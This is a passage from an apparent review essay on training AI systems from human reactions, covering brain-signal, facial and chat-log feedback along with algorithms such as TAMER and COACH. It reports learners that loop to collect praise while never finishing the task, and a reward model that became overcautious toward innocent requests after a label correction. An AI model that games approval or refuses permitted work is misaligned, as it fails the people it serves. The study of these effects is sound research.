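where r_e is the game's own reward for winning, r_a is the reward fitted to the brain signals, and n is the number of games played so far. This needed about 76% fewer reactions, and the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as one without human feedback. The weight on the human part starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and is only 0.15 after 240. People's reactions gave the agent a head start, and the game's own score took over. That fits the weak claim well, but it is not evidence that the reactions would have been enough.

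Xu and colleagues also argue that brain signals are better feedback than key presses. They had online workers label a maze agent's moves by pressing keys. With 1.5 seconds per move, and excluding those who skipped more than half the moves, the workers correctly labelled 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones. With half a second per move, they correctly labelled only 22% of wrong ones. The comparison with brain signals is not quite fair, because the key presses came from anonymous workers at home and the brain signals from volunteers in a laboratory. Still, the results make it plausible that pressing a key for every move is too much to ask of people when an agent acts quickly.

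Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, moved from grid games to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting other objects. With a "sparse" reward, which covered only success and collisions, the arm never learned the task. With a "dense" reward, which also scored how closely it followed an ideal path, it succeeded in 54% of attempts in the last third of training. A third reward added one minus the decoded probability of an error to the sparse reward, and with it the arm succeeded in 39%. Most decoders were 70% to 90% accurate. A few were barely better than chance, but Kim and colleagues found that even weak decoders helped.

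However, the EEG came from existing recordings of twelve people watching a different robot make errors. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so something other than those twelve people must have determined which of its movements counted as errors. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can tolerate a realistic decoder's mistakes, but not that people watching the arm would have reacted at the right moments. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation as large as the 39% average.

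### Blood flow and the problem of new people

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* proposes NEURO-LOOP, a framework for training agents from fNIRS signals. The experiment, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests only the decoder, which uses several seconds of blood-flow data to classify whether an agent is doing well or badly. The researchers recruited 25 people and analysed data from 23. Each person watched or controlled agents in some of these tasks: a robot arm placing a cube, a spacecraft landing on the moon and the game Flappy Bird. The agents that people watched performed well at first, then started choosing bad actions at a random point.

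The decoder's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, averaged 0.79 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same person. Decoders trained on a pool of people scored between 0.61 and 0.72 on new data from the same pool. On people outside the pool, they scored between 0.44 and 0.54, while guessing would have scored 0.50. Adding some data from the new person raised the scores only to between 0.52 and 0.57.

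An assistant with this decoder would start out in a new household with no information about how its owner reacts. It could learn her reactions from events of known quality, but events in ordinary life aren't labelled as good or bad. The assistant would have to make mistakes on purpose or ask her for ratings, which are explicit judgements.

EEG decoders seem to generalise better to new people. Kim and colleagues tested each decoder on a person whose data had not been used to train it, and most still did well. But in a breakdown of the Maze data by Xu and colleagues, covering twelve people, accuracy on wrong moves ranged from 60% for one person to 80% for others. Two equally annoyed owners could therefore have very different effects on what their assistants learn.

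### Faces

A camera is much less intrusive in everyday life than a headband. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, came closest to capturing natural facial reactions, because they never asked participants to teach and told them only that the study was recording their reactions for research. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care.

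Before building a decoder, six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst themselves, by watching the recorded faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing, their average score was 0.21. One scored 0.57, clearly better than chance, and another did worse than chance. So the faces contained the information, but most of the researchers couldn't extract it reliably.

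The decoder used facial muscle movements and head motion from just before and after each event, and it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. Cui and colleagues then tried it live on ten new people. As each person watched, the taxi updated its estimate of which objects were good and drove accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi driving at random, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best behaviour. This decoder transferred to new people better than the fNIRS decoder did, though a random driver is easy to beat. The taxi also had to learn only the objects' values from the faces. There are just six ways to assign three values to three kinds of object, and the taxi could already plan a good route given their values.

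The decoder also worked on a second task without new training data. Fourteen of the original observers watched a real robot arm that was supposed to sort objects so that only aluminium cans went in the recycling bin. The decoder's scores, averaged over the observers, ranked eight of the robot's performances fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. Scores for individual observers were less reliable, which suggests that a company pooling data from many households could learn more from faces than an assistant watching one owner.

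Taste has no objective score to compare facial expressions with, so Jaques and colleagues first asked seven people to rate sketches. Expressions of contentment and amusement went with higher ratings, while sadness and concentration, which looks much like frowning, went with lower ones. They then collected the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches. The drawing program had already learned from a large collection of human drawings and represented each sketch as a list of 128 numbers. One network, in effect a reward model, learned to predict people's expressions from these numbers, and another learned to change the numbers so that the predicted expressions improved.

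In a later comparison of new sketches, people preferred the retrained program's work 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. This is the most convincing of the facial results because it measures what people said they liked, not only whether they smiled more. After retraining, the cats had bigger, smiling faces and whiskers. The program could already draw cats, so a few hundred reactions steered an existing ability. That fits the weak claim and is at least compatible with the middle one.

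### Adding a brain signal to preference training

The experiments so far trained small systems. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using brain signals to train the large models behind today's assistants. Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain. It adds one term to the usual objective of preference training:

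J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise J. Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, and E is an average over many of both. The reward model's score for the answer, r, is a standard term. So is the last term, which compares the answer's probability under the current policy π with its probability under a reference policy π_ref, to discourage the model from drifting too far from where it started. The new term, B, is a number derived from brain activity connected with valuing things. The weights α and β set how much the brain signal and the drift penalty count, and with α at 0 the formula is ordinary preference training.

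Suppose the reward model scores two condolence letters at 0.6 each, but readers' brain signals are +0.5 for one and −0.3 for the other. With α at 0.2, the letters score 0.70 and 0.54 before the drift penalty, so training will favour the one with the more positive brain response. Nobody could read every letter a model writes during training, so Donoso suggests that a second model could predict B from earlier recordings, just as a reward model predicts ratings.

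The argument for B is that brain activity carries information that people's actions don't reveal. A rater who clicks "better" may have been certain or may have nearly clicked the other button, and a measure of confidence could be used to give the hesitant click less weight. Donoso also thinks that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little. The paper is purely theoretical, though, and B is meant to complement ratings. The raters would still be people at work who know they are judging.

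Recording brain activity is also difficult in practice, because some of the regions that Donoso would most like to record, such as the ventral striatum, lie deep in the brain. EEG mainly records the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and fNIRS reaches only the cortex's surface. Functional magnetic resonance imaging covers the whole brain, but the person has to lie still inside a scanner, so the richest signals in the proposal cannot be collected in everyday settings such as a kitchen.

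Donoso cites *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) as possible early evidence. Ten people each judged 130 computer-generated images while wearing an EEG cap, and the best decoder distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied reactions with 81% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to trigger revisions. When it detected dissatisfaction, another model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator produced a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%.

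This result is useful for people who can't speak or type, for whom Zhang and colleagues designed the system. It is weak evidence for Donoso's formula, because no model learned anything. The image generator's parameters stayed fixed, and the brain signal only determined when to stop. The critic model had to identify what was wrong with the picture without help from that signal. And since the 65% refers to first attempts, some of the improvement may come from trying again.

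### What the signals mean

A decoder can identify an expression correctly and still infer the wrong judgement from it. Jaques and colleagues observed one viewer smiling broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. People also smiled at the idea of a computer making drawings, or at their own faces on the webcam. Earlier research had found that many people smile when they are frustrated, so a user might well smile at an assistant that keeps making the same mistake.

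Such errors do more damage than random ones. Suppose a decoder is right 80% of the time and turns approval into +1 and disapproval into −1. If its mistakes are random, a good action gets an average reward of 0.6 and a bad one −0.6, so a learner that can repeat both often enough will still come to favour the good one. But if people reliably smile at a certain kind of failure, the decoder will reward that failure, and more data will only reinforce the learner's error.

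Error-related potentials may not be pure judgements either. Poole and Lee describe another brain response that accompanies surprise, which occurs about 300 milliseconds after an event and is larger for rarer events. They warn that overlapping responses are hard to separate. Where errors are rarer than correct actions, a decoder could partly be detecting surprise. An assistant trained on the decoder's output might learn to avoid anything its owner didn't expect, including improvements.

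Some failures also produce weaker signals than others. In the Maze data of Xu and colleagues, the decoder correctly classified 77% of wrong moves into a new square but only 72% of wrong decisions to stay put. Nine of the ten errors it detected best were wrong moves. The difference is small, but an observer of the maze can see the square that the agent should have entered. An owner whose assistant fails to give a reminder may not notice the omission, and so may not react at all.

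The choice of training labels also matters. Xu and colleagues, Cui and colleagues and the NEURO-LOOP team all took their labels from the task, so their decoders estimate how well an agent is doing. That matches a person's judgement only if the person was watching and understood the game. Jaques and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used people's own opinions, which is closer to what human reward requires. But Zhang and colleagues discarded every trial in which a person rated the same image differently a moment later. This makes the data cleaner but leaves out the mixed feelings that are common in ordinary life.

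Reactions also change over time. The more sketches people had seen, the sadder and less concentrated they looked, whatever was on the screen. A learner that ignored this drift would treat the sadness as evidence that its later work was worse, and the lower concentration as evidence that it was better. Measuring each reaction against the person's recent average would remove most of the drift, but it would also hide real, growing disappointment with the assistant.

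### From a screen to a household

In nearly all these experiments, a person watched one agent do one thing on a screen, with nothing else to attend to. Even so, NEURO-LOOP's participants called watching the lander and Flappy Bird "boring", and the researchers suspect that this weakened the signals. Cui and colleagues point out that people in real settings are usually busy with their own tasks, so a system would first have to work out whether a person was reacting to it or to something else. For example, the owner who frowns while her assistant is talking may be reading an email from her landlord.

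Mistakes are also rarer with a good assistant than in experiments, which need plenty of them. If a decoder correctly identifies 80% of mistakes and 80% of correct actions, and an assistant gets 50 actions in 1,000 wrong, the decoder will flag 40 of the 50 mistakes but also 190 of the 950 correct actions. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17%, will be real. Reactions to the landlord's email will add more false alarms. The share of real alarms falls as the assistant improves, so involuntary reactions are likely to be most useful early in learning. Xu and colleagues' method fits this pattern because it gives these reactions less weight as learning proceeds.

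The tasks in these experiments are very different from running a household. Catching an egg, placing a can and drawing a cat all produce a result that anyone can see and assess within seconds. The experiments didn't include reactions to a tax return or a boiler diagnosis, where half a second of brain activity could at best show whether the first line looked right.

Jaques and colleagues went furthest beyond the laboratory. They tested their sketches on people using their own webcams, with no experimenter present, and detected more amusement and less sadness than with the original program's drawings. However, these people were still looking at sketches on request. Work from 2026 has moved towards more practical uses, but still under controlled conditions. Zhang and colleagues recorded their participants in a laboratory, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* kept people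 in front of a monitor. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) explores brain-based reward models for driving, an everyday activity. But a general assistant would have to learn many unrelated tasks from the same owner's reactions, and none of the experiments described here trained a single learner this way.

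## What a person's judgement tells a learner

Even if the decoder never makes a mistake, the learner still has to interpret the judgements it reads, and an interpretation can sound reasonable but be wrong. Suppose a household assistant starts descaling the kettle, the owner says "oh, good", and the assistant correctly registers that she approves. She may be enjoying the moment or thinking of next week's tea. She may only mean that this is better than what the assistant usually does at that hour, or she may be telling it what to do from now on. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, argues that every algorithm for learning from a person rests on some such interpretation, even an algorithm that only counts presses of a "good" and a "bad" button.

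### Four readings of one reaction

Let s stand for the situation, a for the assistant's action and f for the owner's reaction as a number. If f is an immediate reward, it covers only the present moment, and the learner has to work out the later consequences itself. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q of the return from each action and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (f + γV(s′))

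Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation. If descaling the kettle earns +1 and leads to a situation worth 5, and γ is 0.9, the estimate moves towards 5.5.

If f is the long-run value of the action, the owner has already taken next week's tea into account. The learner only has to predict her reaction and choose the action with the highest prediction, Ĥ:

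Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α × (f − Ĥ(s, a))

This is the Q-learning formula with γ set to 0, so the learner ignores everything after the next reaction.

An advantage is the difference between an action's value and the value of the learner's usual behaviour in that situation, Q(s, a) − V(s). If f is an advantage, the learner can use it to adjust the parameters θ of its policy π directly:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇log π(a|s)

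The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, so any positive f, however small, raises the action's probability, and any negative f lowers it.

Lastly, f may be a message about the policy that the owner wants, π*. The learner then treats it as evidence:

P(π* | f) ∝ P(f | s, a, π*) × P(π*)

Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that she wants the kettle descaled on Sundays, and that she says "good" to 90% of the actions she wants and 20% of those she doesn't. One "good" raises the probability to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. A hundredth would add almost nothing, so a learner that interprets praise this way has no reason to keep collecting it.

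### A loop that pays better than the goal

The choice of reading can decide whether a learner ever finishes a task. Imagine a trainer who wants a robot to reach a goal three steps away. She gives it +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends at the goal. With immediate rewards and γ at 0.99, the robot's options are worth

- walking to the goal: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97
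- stepping forward and back for ever: (1 − 0.99 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

so a robot that maximises its return never arrives. The trainer's numbers look sensible, but reaching the goal ends the supply of praise. She could prevent the loop by adding a bonus of about 24 at the goal, or by making a step back cost as much as a step forward earns. A robot with γ at 0 just compares +1 with −0.5 and walks to the goal. The trouble starts when γ exceeds about 0.82, because a robot one step from the goal then does better by turning round.

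Knox and Stone identified this "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and studied it at length in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). They found that of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive than negative reward even though their programs cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

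Online volunteers trained a simulated robot to cross a small grid by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Knox and Stone fitted a reward function to each person's key presses, and 35 of the 42 functions contained at least one loop of moves that earned positive total reward. The more weight the robots gave to future reward (γ), the less often they reached the goal. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most trainers ended up giving more punishment than reward, apparently because nothing else worked.

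The hill-climbing car gives the clearest comparison, because Knox and Stone ran the same 19 fitted reward functions at different discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, all 19 produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99 all but one did. Yet the predicted approval per attempt was higher at 1 than at 0 for every trainer. A learner can therefore become much better at earning approval while becoming useless at the task, which directly challenges the premise that maximising this reward produces competence. More capable systems could game approval in cleverer ways, but this failure can result simply from how the rewards add up.

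### TAMER, which counts only the next judgement

Knox and Stone's own method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), avoids the loop by treating a reaction as the long-run value of an action. It works in four steps:

1. A person watches the learner and gives positive or negative feedback whenever they like.
2. Because people take time to react, the program spreads each signal over several recent actions, with more weight on those that the person probably meant.
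3. It adjusts Ĥ, its estimate of the person's feedback for each situation and action, to fit these signals.
4. In each new situation it takes the action with the highest estimate.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended this to learning from images by using a neural network for Ĥ. Their test was the Atari game Bowling, where the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. For each signal h, the program reduces the error

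w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the person was reacting to that action. Warnell and colleagues gave equal weight to every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds and zero weight to all others. The program also stored old signals and trained on them repeatedly, since people reacted only about once every 25 time steps.

Nine people each trained a player for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. On average, the trained players overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional games tester by the end. Six of the nine beat the person who had trained them. Two standard methods that learned from the game's own score made no progress in 15 minutes, and earlier work had found that 50 to 100 million steps were not enough, probably because the game rarely gives points. So human reward can teach a skill quickly when learning from a game's score does not work, and the judge need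 not be better at the task than the learner.

This result supports the strong claim less than it seems to. Before anyone gave feedback, a network had already learned, from screens of random play, to compress the two latest screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. The human signals only had to train a small network on top of that. The trainers also tended to wait until the pins fell, so their reactions included the outcome and required no foresight. A four-second window is long enough for bowling but too short for a slower task such as a tax return, so designers have to set the delay for each task. In the work described below, MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds for a robot, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that just over a second worked better in another setting.

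### Who does the planning?

A learner with γ at 0 can't get caught in the loop, but it can't plan for later reward either. Knox and Stone say that its trainer must "micromanage" it. An assistant organising a house move could learn to book the van before packing the boxes if the owner approved of each step in the right order, but it would only be memorising her plan. If the van company went bankrupt, the assistant would have no reason to prefer one alternative to another until she reacted to them. This is a serious limitation because general intelligence, as defined here, includes coping with unfamiliar tasks.

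Knox and Stone found a way to let learners give more weight to future reward. They repeated the grid experiment, but sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so it could keep earning reward. In the three-step example with γ at 0.99, a robot that kept completing the course would earn +1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100, compared with 25.4 for stepping back and forth. In the new experiment, robots with γ at 0.99 did at least as well as those with lower values.

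The far-sighted robots also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the goal five times and started them from squares off the best path. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from every such square. When Knox and Stone then blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so with γ at 0.9, one of 12 with γ at 1, and none with γ below 0.9. This is the most encouraging result here for using human reward to train general abilities, because nearly half of the far-sighted robots coped with a change that nobody had trained them for. Knox and Stone call it a "tantalizing prospect" that such a learner might find far better policies than its trainer had in mind.

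But the robots' world was easy to plan in. The program had a complete map of its 30 squares and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step. When Knox and Stone used a method that concentrated on squares near the robot, as learners in large environments generally must, performance fell sharply. People's generosity was probably the cause again, because familiar squares had collected praise while unvisited ones still had a value of zero, so the robot stayed where it had already been. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications at the time and left far-sighted learning to research.

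The right discount factor may also depend on the person. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tentatively suggests that a learner should discount the future the way its evaluator did when judging. But few people discount by a constant factor per step unless they have trained in something like finance.

### Praise that depends on the learner's habits

Another weakness of TAMER's reading is that it relies on people reacting the same way to the same action in the same situation. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that was supposed to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing a green area. One group of online participants watched it go straight through the green area twice, another watched it take a safe detour twice, and a third watched it take the best route twice.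 On the third attempt, every group saw the dog take the detour, so the only difference was how it had behaved before. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen it cross the green area rated its first step +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the detour and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

An action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does, also changes as the learner's behaviour changes. Suppose that interrupting the owner's phone call is worth 0 to her, waiting for a pause is worth 5 and leaving a silent note is worth 10. Waiting has an advantage of about +5 if the assistant nearly always interrupts, but about −5 once it nearly always leaves a note. As a good habit becomes reliable, its advantage falls to zero, so the owner can stop praising it without harm.

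MacGlashan and colleagues built this reading into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). COACH replaces the critic, the part of a learner that compares results with the value function's estimates, with the person's feedback. It then applies the policy update given above. It also keeps a fading record of recent actions, so feedback can affect more than the latest action.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER the robot learned only the three simpler behaviours, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. To see why, suppose that a burst of praise has raised TAMER's estimate for staying still to 10, while its estimate for moving forward is 5. If the robot stays still and gets a single +1, that praise pulls the estimate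 for staying still down towards 1, and eventually the robot moves off. Under COACH the same +1 makes staying still more likely. The comparison is informal, since the trainer had helped to design COACH, but the forgetting follows from TAMER's update rule and doesn't depend on the trainer's skill.

Ideally, one algorithm would work whatever the evaluator means by their feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it doesn't discount properly. They proved that a corrected version converges when feedback is an immediate reward, an advantage, or 1 for the action the trainer wants and 0 for any other. In grid simulations, the corrected version did well with all three kinds of feedback, whereas TAMER failed with immediate rewards.

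The proof for the 1-or-0 feedback assumes that there is always another correct action to take. A learner that always acts correctly then earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mistake removes a term, so maximising the sum gives the policy that the trainer wants. But when the episode ends at a goal three steps away, the correct route is again worth 2.97, while stepping forward and back earns a 1 every other step, for a total of about 50. A learner that maximises the sum of the labels will therefore still loop, even when the trainer labels every action accurately.

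### Praise as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues used loops, series of actions that a learner can repeat to collect more praise, to test whether people mean their praise as something to accumulate. Loops ruin the training of a learner that maximises reward but do no harm to one that reads praise as a sign of what is correct.

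Thirty-nine people were first shown a series of dogs, each taking a single step in a garden. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of the flowerbeds. People responded to each step with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats, and also said which combinations of reward and punishment they thought a dog would prefer to nothing. Judged by those answers, 36 of the 39 had rewarded at least one loop of steps, leading back to where it began, that a treat-seeking dog would be glad to repeat. On average, people's rewards and punishments almost exactly balanced, so generosity alone doesn't explain theResult.

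Ho and colleagues tested whether trainers would correct themselves once they saw a dog going in circles. They had 180 people each train a virtual dog, controlled by one of six learning programs, for ten simulated days. Two programs treated feedback as messages, and four were designed to maximise it. All six learned to stay on the path, but people could reliably teach only the first two to go into the house. The other four kept collecting praise along the way. Their trainers did not reduce the praise, and those whose dogs could plan ahead gave slightly more of it than those whose dogs couldn't. The task wasn't too hard for these programs, since a simulated trainer succeeded with all six by giving a large reward for arriving and otherwise only punishing mistakes. The main result held in two further experiments of the same size, including one where the learner was a child on the way to the bathroom.

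This fits other evidence that people treat rewards and punishments as communication. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message. Ho and colleagues also describe earlier research on learners who believed that their teacher knew their ability. These learners took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because people don't praise experts for easy tasks. An AI assistant that is warmly thanked for a simple task, such as setting a timer, should perhaps infer that its user expects little of it.

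No single interpretation fits all the feedback people give. When Ho and colleagues showed people a dog that had completed the task perfectly for seven days running, praise for the intermediate steps had shrunk but not disappeared. It would have fallen to zero if it reflected only advantage, and would not have fallen at all if it only marked steps as correct. Participants also differed in what they rewarded. In the first experiment, about two-fifths rewarded correct steps, while another two-fifths rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to say that the dog was allowed to be there.

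These findings are a problem for the argument that a learner becomes capable by maximising human reward, because people don't give praise that is fit to maximise. The better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people were at training it. A learner can avoid this problem by using people's reactions as evidence of what they want, then pursuing that. This is still human reward, because the learner's target comes from human judgements. It can also support long-range planning, since a learner that has inferred a goal can find its own way to reach it.

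But inference needs a list of possibilities to choose from. In Ho and colleagues' garden of nine squares, one message reader chose among 2,592 possible policies. Another chose among only the 398 that would make sense if each square were good, bad or neutral in itself. This second reader did worse in the first of the training experiments because it initially interpreted praise along the path as a sign that the path was a good place to be. Nobody could write out such a list for a real household, and a learner with no information about people could hardly guess which goals were plausible. A pretrained model has learned from text about kettles, house moves and what people generally want from them. The message reading therefore favours the middle claim over the strong one.

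It also fits explicit judgements better than implicit ones, because all these trainers knew they were teaching. An owner's frown at the tomatoes may be evidence of what she wants, but she doesn't mean it as a message to the assistant. Cederborg warns that smiles and frowns need their own studies, because nobody can assume they work like button presses.

### Working out what a reaction means without labels

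Every method so far assumes that the program can tell approval from disapproval. *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, a 2021 paper by Tengyang Xie, John Langford and colleagues, examines whether a learner could learn to do this without the labelled events that decoders for faces and brain activity need. The learner sees a situation, acts and observes a reaction, such as a sound or a gesture. Nobody tells it whether the reaction was good or bad, so it has to learn a policy and a decoder together.

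The method looks for the pair that maximises

(average decoded reward under the policy) − (average decoded reward when acting at random)

Suppose the assistant can do ten things when its owner comes home, and only one of them, which depends on the day, pleases her. She hums when she is pleased and clicks her tongue when she isn't. If the assistant always picks the right action and decodes humming as approval, its average decoded approval is 1, compared with 0.1 for random actions, so the pair scores 0.9. If it always annoys her and decodes clicking as approval, its average is also 1, but random actions make her click 90% of the time, so the pair scores only 0.1. The assistant can therefore discover without labels that humming is good. In the paper's demonstration, a program had to name handwritten digits, and its only feedback was a picture of a handwritten 1 when it was right and a 0 when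 it was wrong. It learned to name the digits without being told which picture meant success.

The same example shows why the method needs two assumptions. The first is that random behaviour usually fails. If the assistant had only two possible actions and each pleased her half the time, the correct pair and its mirror image would both score 0.5, and no amount of data could distinguish them. The second is that her reaction depends only on whether she is satisfied. If she tapped her foot whenever the assistant played music, even music she disliked, an assistant that always played music and decoded foot-tapping as approval would score 1 − 0.1, or 0.9, the same as one that really pleased her.

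Later versions relax the second assumption without removing it. A 2022 follow-up, *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, lets the reaction depend on the action as well, but not otherwise on the situation. The personalised version that AIhub describes lets users react in different ways, but each user's reaction must depend on their satisfaction and not on what the system showed them.

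Daily life breaks these conditions all the time. The owner may frown because of an email from her landlord, in which case her reaction depends on the situation, or laugh at a joke she would rather not have heard, in which case it depends on the action. The assumption about random behaviour is safer, since most random actions in a kitchen would annoy anybody, but it becomes less useful as the assistant improves. When a pretrained assistant chooses between two competent holiday plans, either might please her, and a reaction the assistant has never seen before could mean approval or disapproval.

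## Judgements gathered from everyday use of AI systems

Suppose the owner types to her assistant instead of talking to it. She asks it to shorten a letter to the council, but it shortens a letter to her bank from the same folder. "No, I meant the other file," she writes. It shortens the right letter, and she answers, "Better, but keep the bit about the drains." The assistant restores that part. She sends the letter and closes her laptop without replying.

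"No" and "better" are both judgements, and each comes with an instruction. The last of the three versions was the best, but the log contains no reaction to it.

Conversations with language models are the largest real-life source of implicit judgements, and researchers can read these judgements without cameras or electrodes. If everyday reactions can teach a machine general abilities, the effect should be easiest to find in these conversations. All the learners in this research start from pretrained models, so the results are evidence only about the middle and weak claims.

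### Who reacts, and when

Most of this research uses WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. The users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs, and they used it for daily tasks (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*).

Estimates of how often users judge an answer vary widely. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify follow-up messages and found that in about 36% of them the user tried the same request again and gave some feedback. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a different model to classify 10,000 follow-ups and counted 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.

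Researchers disagree partly about how to interpret a user's follow-up. Liu and colleagues treat a request for missing information as a complaint, and Jin and colleagues read "Could you provide more details?" as a sign of dissatisfaction. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, and so as mild approval. The same message could therefore lower the reward in one system and raise it in another. A follow-up may also just move the task along. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which infers people's preferences from their past conversations, assumes only that people intervene, on average, to get a more satisfying next answer.

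All three teams found that praise is rare. Complaints are more common late in a conversation. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback, although the average conversation has only two or three turns. Much of the feedback therefore comes from people who kept trying after their task went wrong, because satisfied people and people who have given up tend to leave.

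If users complain about bad answers more readily than they praise good ones, their feedback will make an assistant look worse than it is. Suppose 80 of its 100 answers are good, and users complain about half of the bad ones but praise only one good answer in forty. The log will contain ten complaints and two compliments, so 83% of the feedback will be negative even though 80% of the answers were good. A learner can still use this feedback to compare answers to similar requests, because worse answers will draw more complaints. But it can't tell from complaints alone which kinds of task it is bad at, since people may complain more readily about some tasks than others.

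Praise is also biased. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than random requests. In examples they read, people praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Keeping only the verdict

Peng and colleagues reduce each reaction to a score, which makes their method the closest of these to human reward as defined here. They built a reward model, WildReward, in four steps:

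1. A language model reads each follow-up and places the user's satisfaction with the previous answer on one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Unclear cases go in the middle.
2. If the user was clearly pleased by a neighbouring answer on a similar subject, the program moves an unclear case up to positive. This added about 12,000 examples.
3. The language model looks for complaints about refusals that were justified, and the program corrects those labels.
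4. The program discards the remaining unclear cases, which leaves 186,000 answers with labels from 1 to 4.

For any new answer, the reward model then estimates the probability that the user's satisfaction y would exceed each level, and adds up the results:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give the answer a score of 2.6, between "the user corrects an error" (2) and "the user carries on with interest" (3).

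The third step changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With it, a smaller version of the reward model scored a justified refusal above a harmful answer in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% without it. A few hundred reactions that are wrong in the same direction can evidently change a whole area of behaviour. But the correction went too far, and accuracy at ranking helpful answers to innocent requests first fell from 97% to 72%.

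WildReward did worse than most conventional reward models on one general benchmark. On a harder test, which checks whether a reward model can pick the correct answer when style and length are misleading, it scored 70%, while the best of eight conventional models scored 63%. Peng and colleagues suggest that people using a model for their own purposes complain about answers that are long and wrong. This is encouraging because it means everyday verdicts reflect more than an answer's style.

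They then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts from a different collection, and WildReward picked the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, then made the model more likely to produce the best answer relative to the worst. When the model instead wrote all its answers before training began, the method brought almost no improvement. Apparently the model's answers have to be judged as it changes, and a household that reacts to an AI system every day would at least provide current judgements.

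### Learning from the words of a correction

A user's reply such as "No, I meant the other file" contains much more information than a low score. Jin and colleagues developed two methods for using such messages, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. In the first, the model rewrites its earlier answer in light of the user's follow-up, and preference training then favours the rewrite over the original. The model also summarises each user's tastes from earlier conversations and takes the summary into account. The second method covers requests that nobody commented on. The model writes 64 answers, and an existing reward model, given the summary of the user's tastes, picks the best and the worst.

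ChatGPT wrote the original answers, but Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on its output, so they had Llama write replacements to fit the users' messages. The complaints were therefore about answers that were not in the training data.

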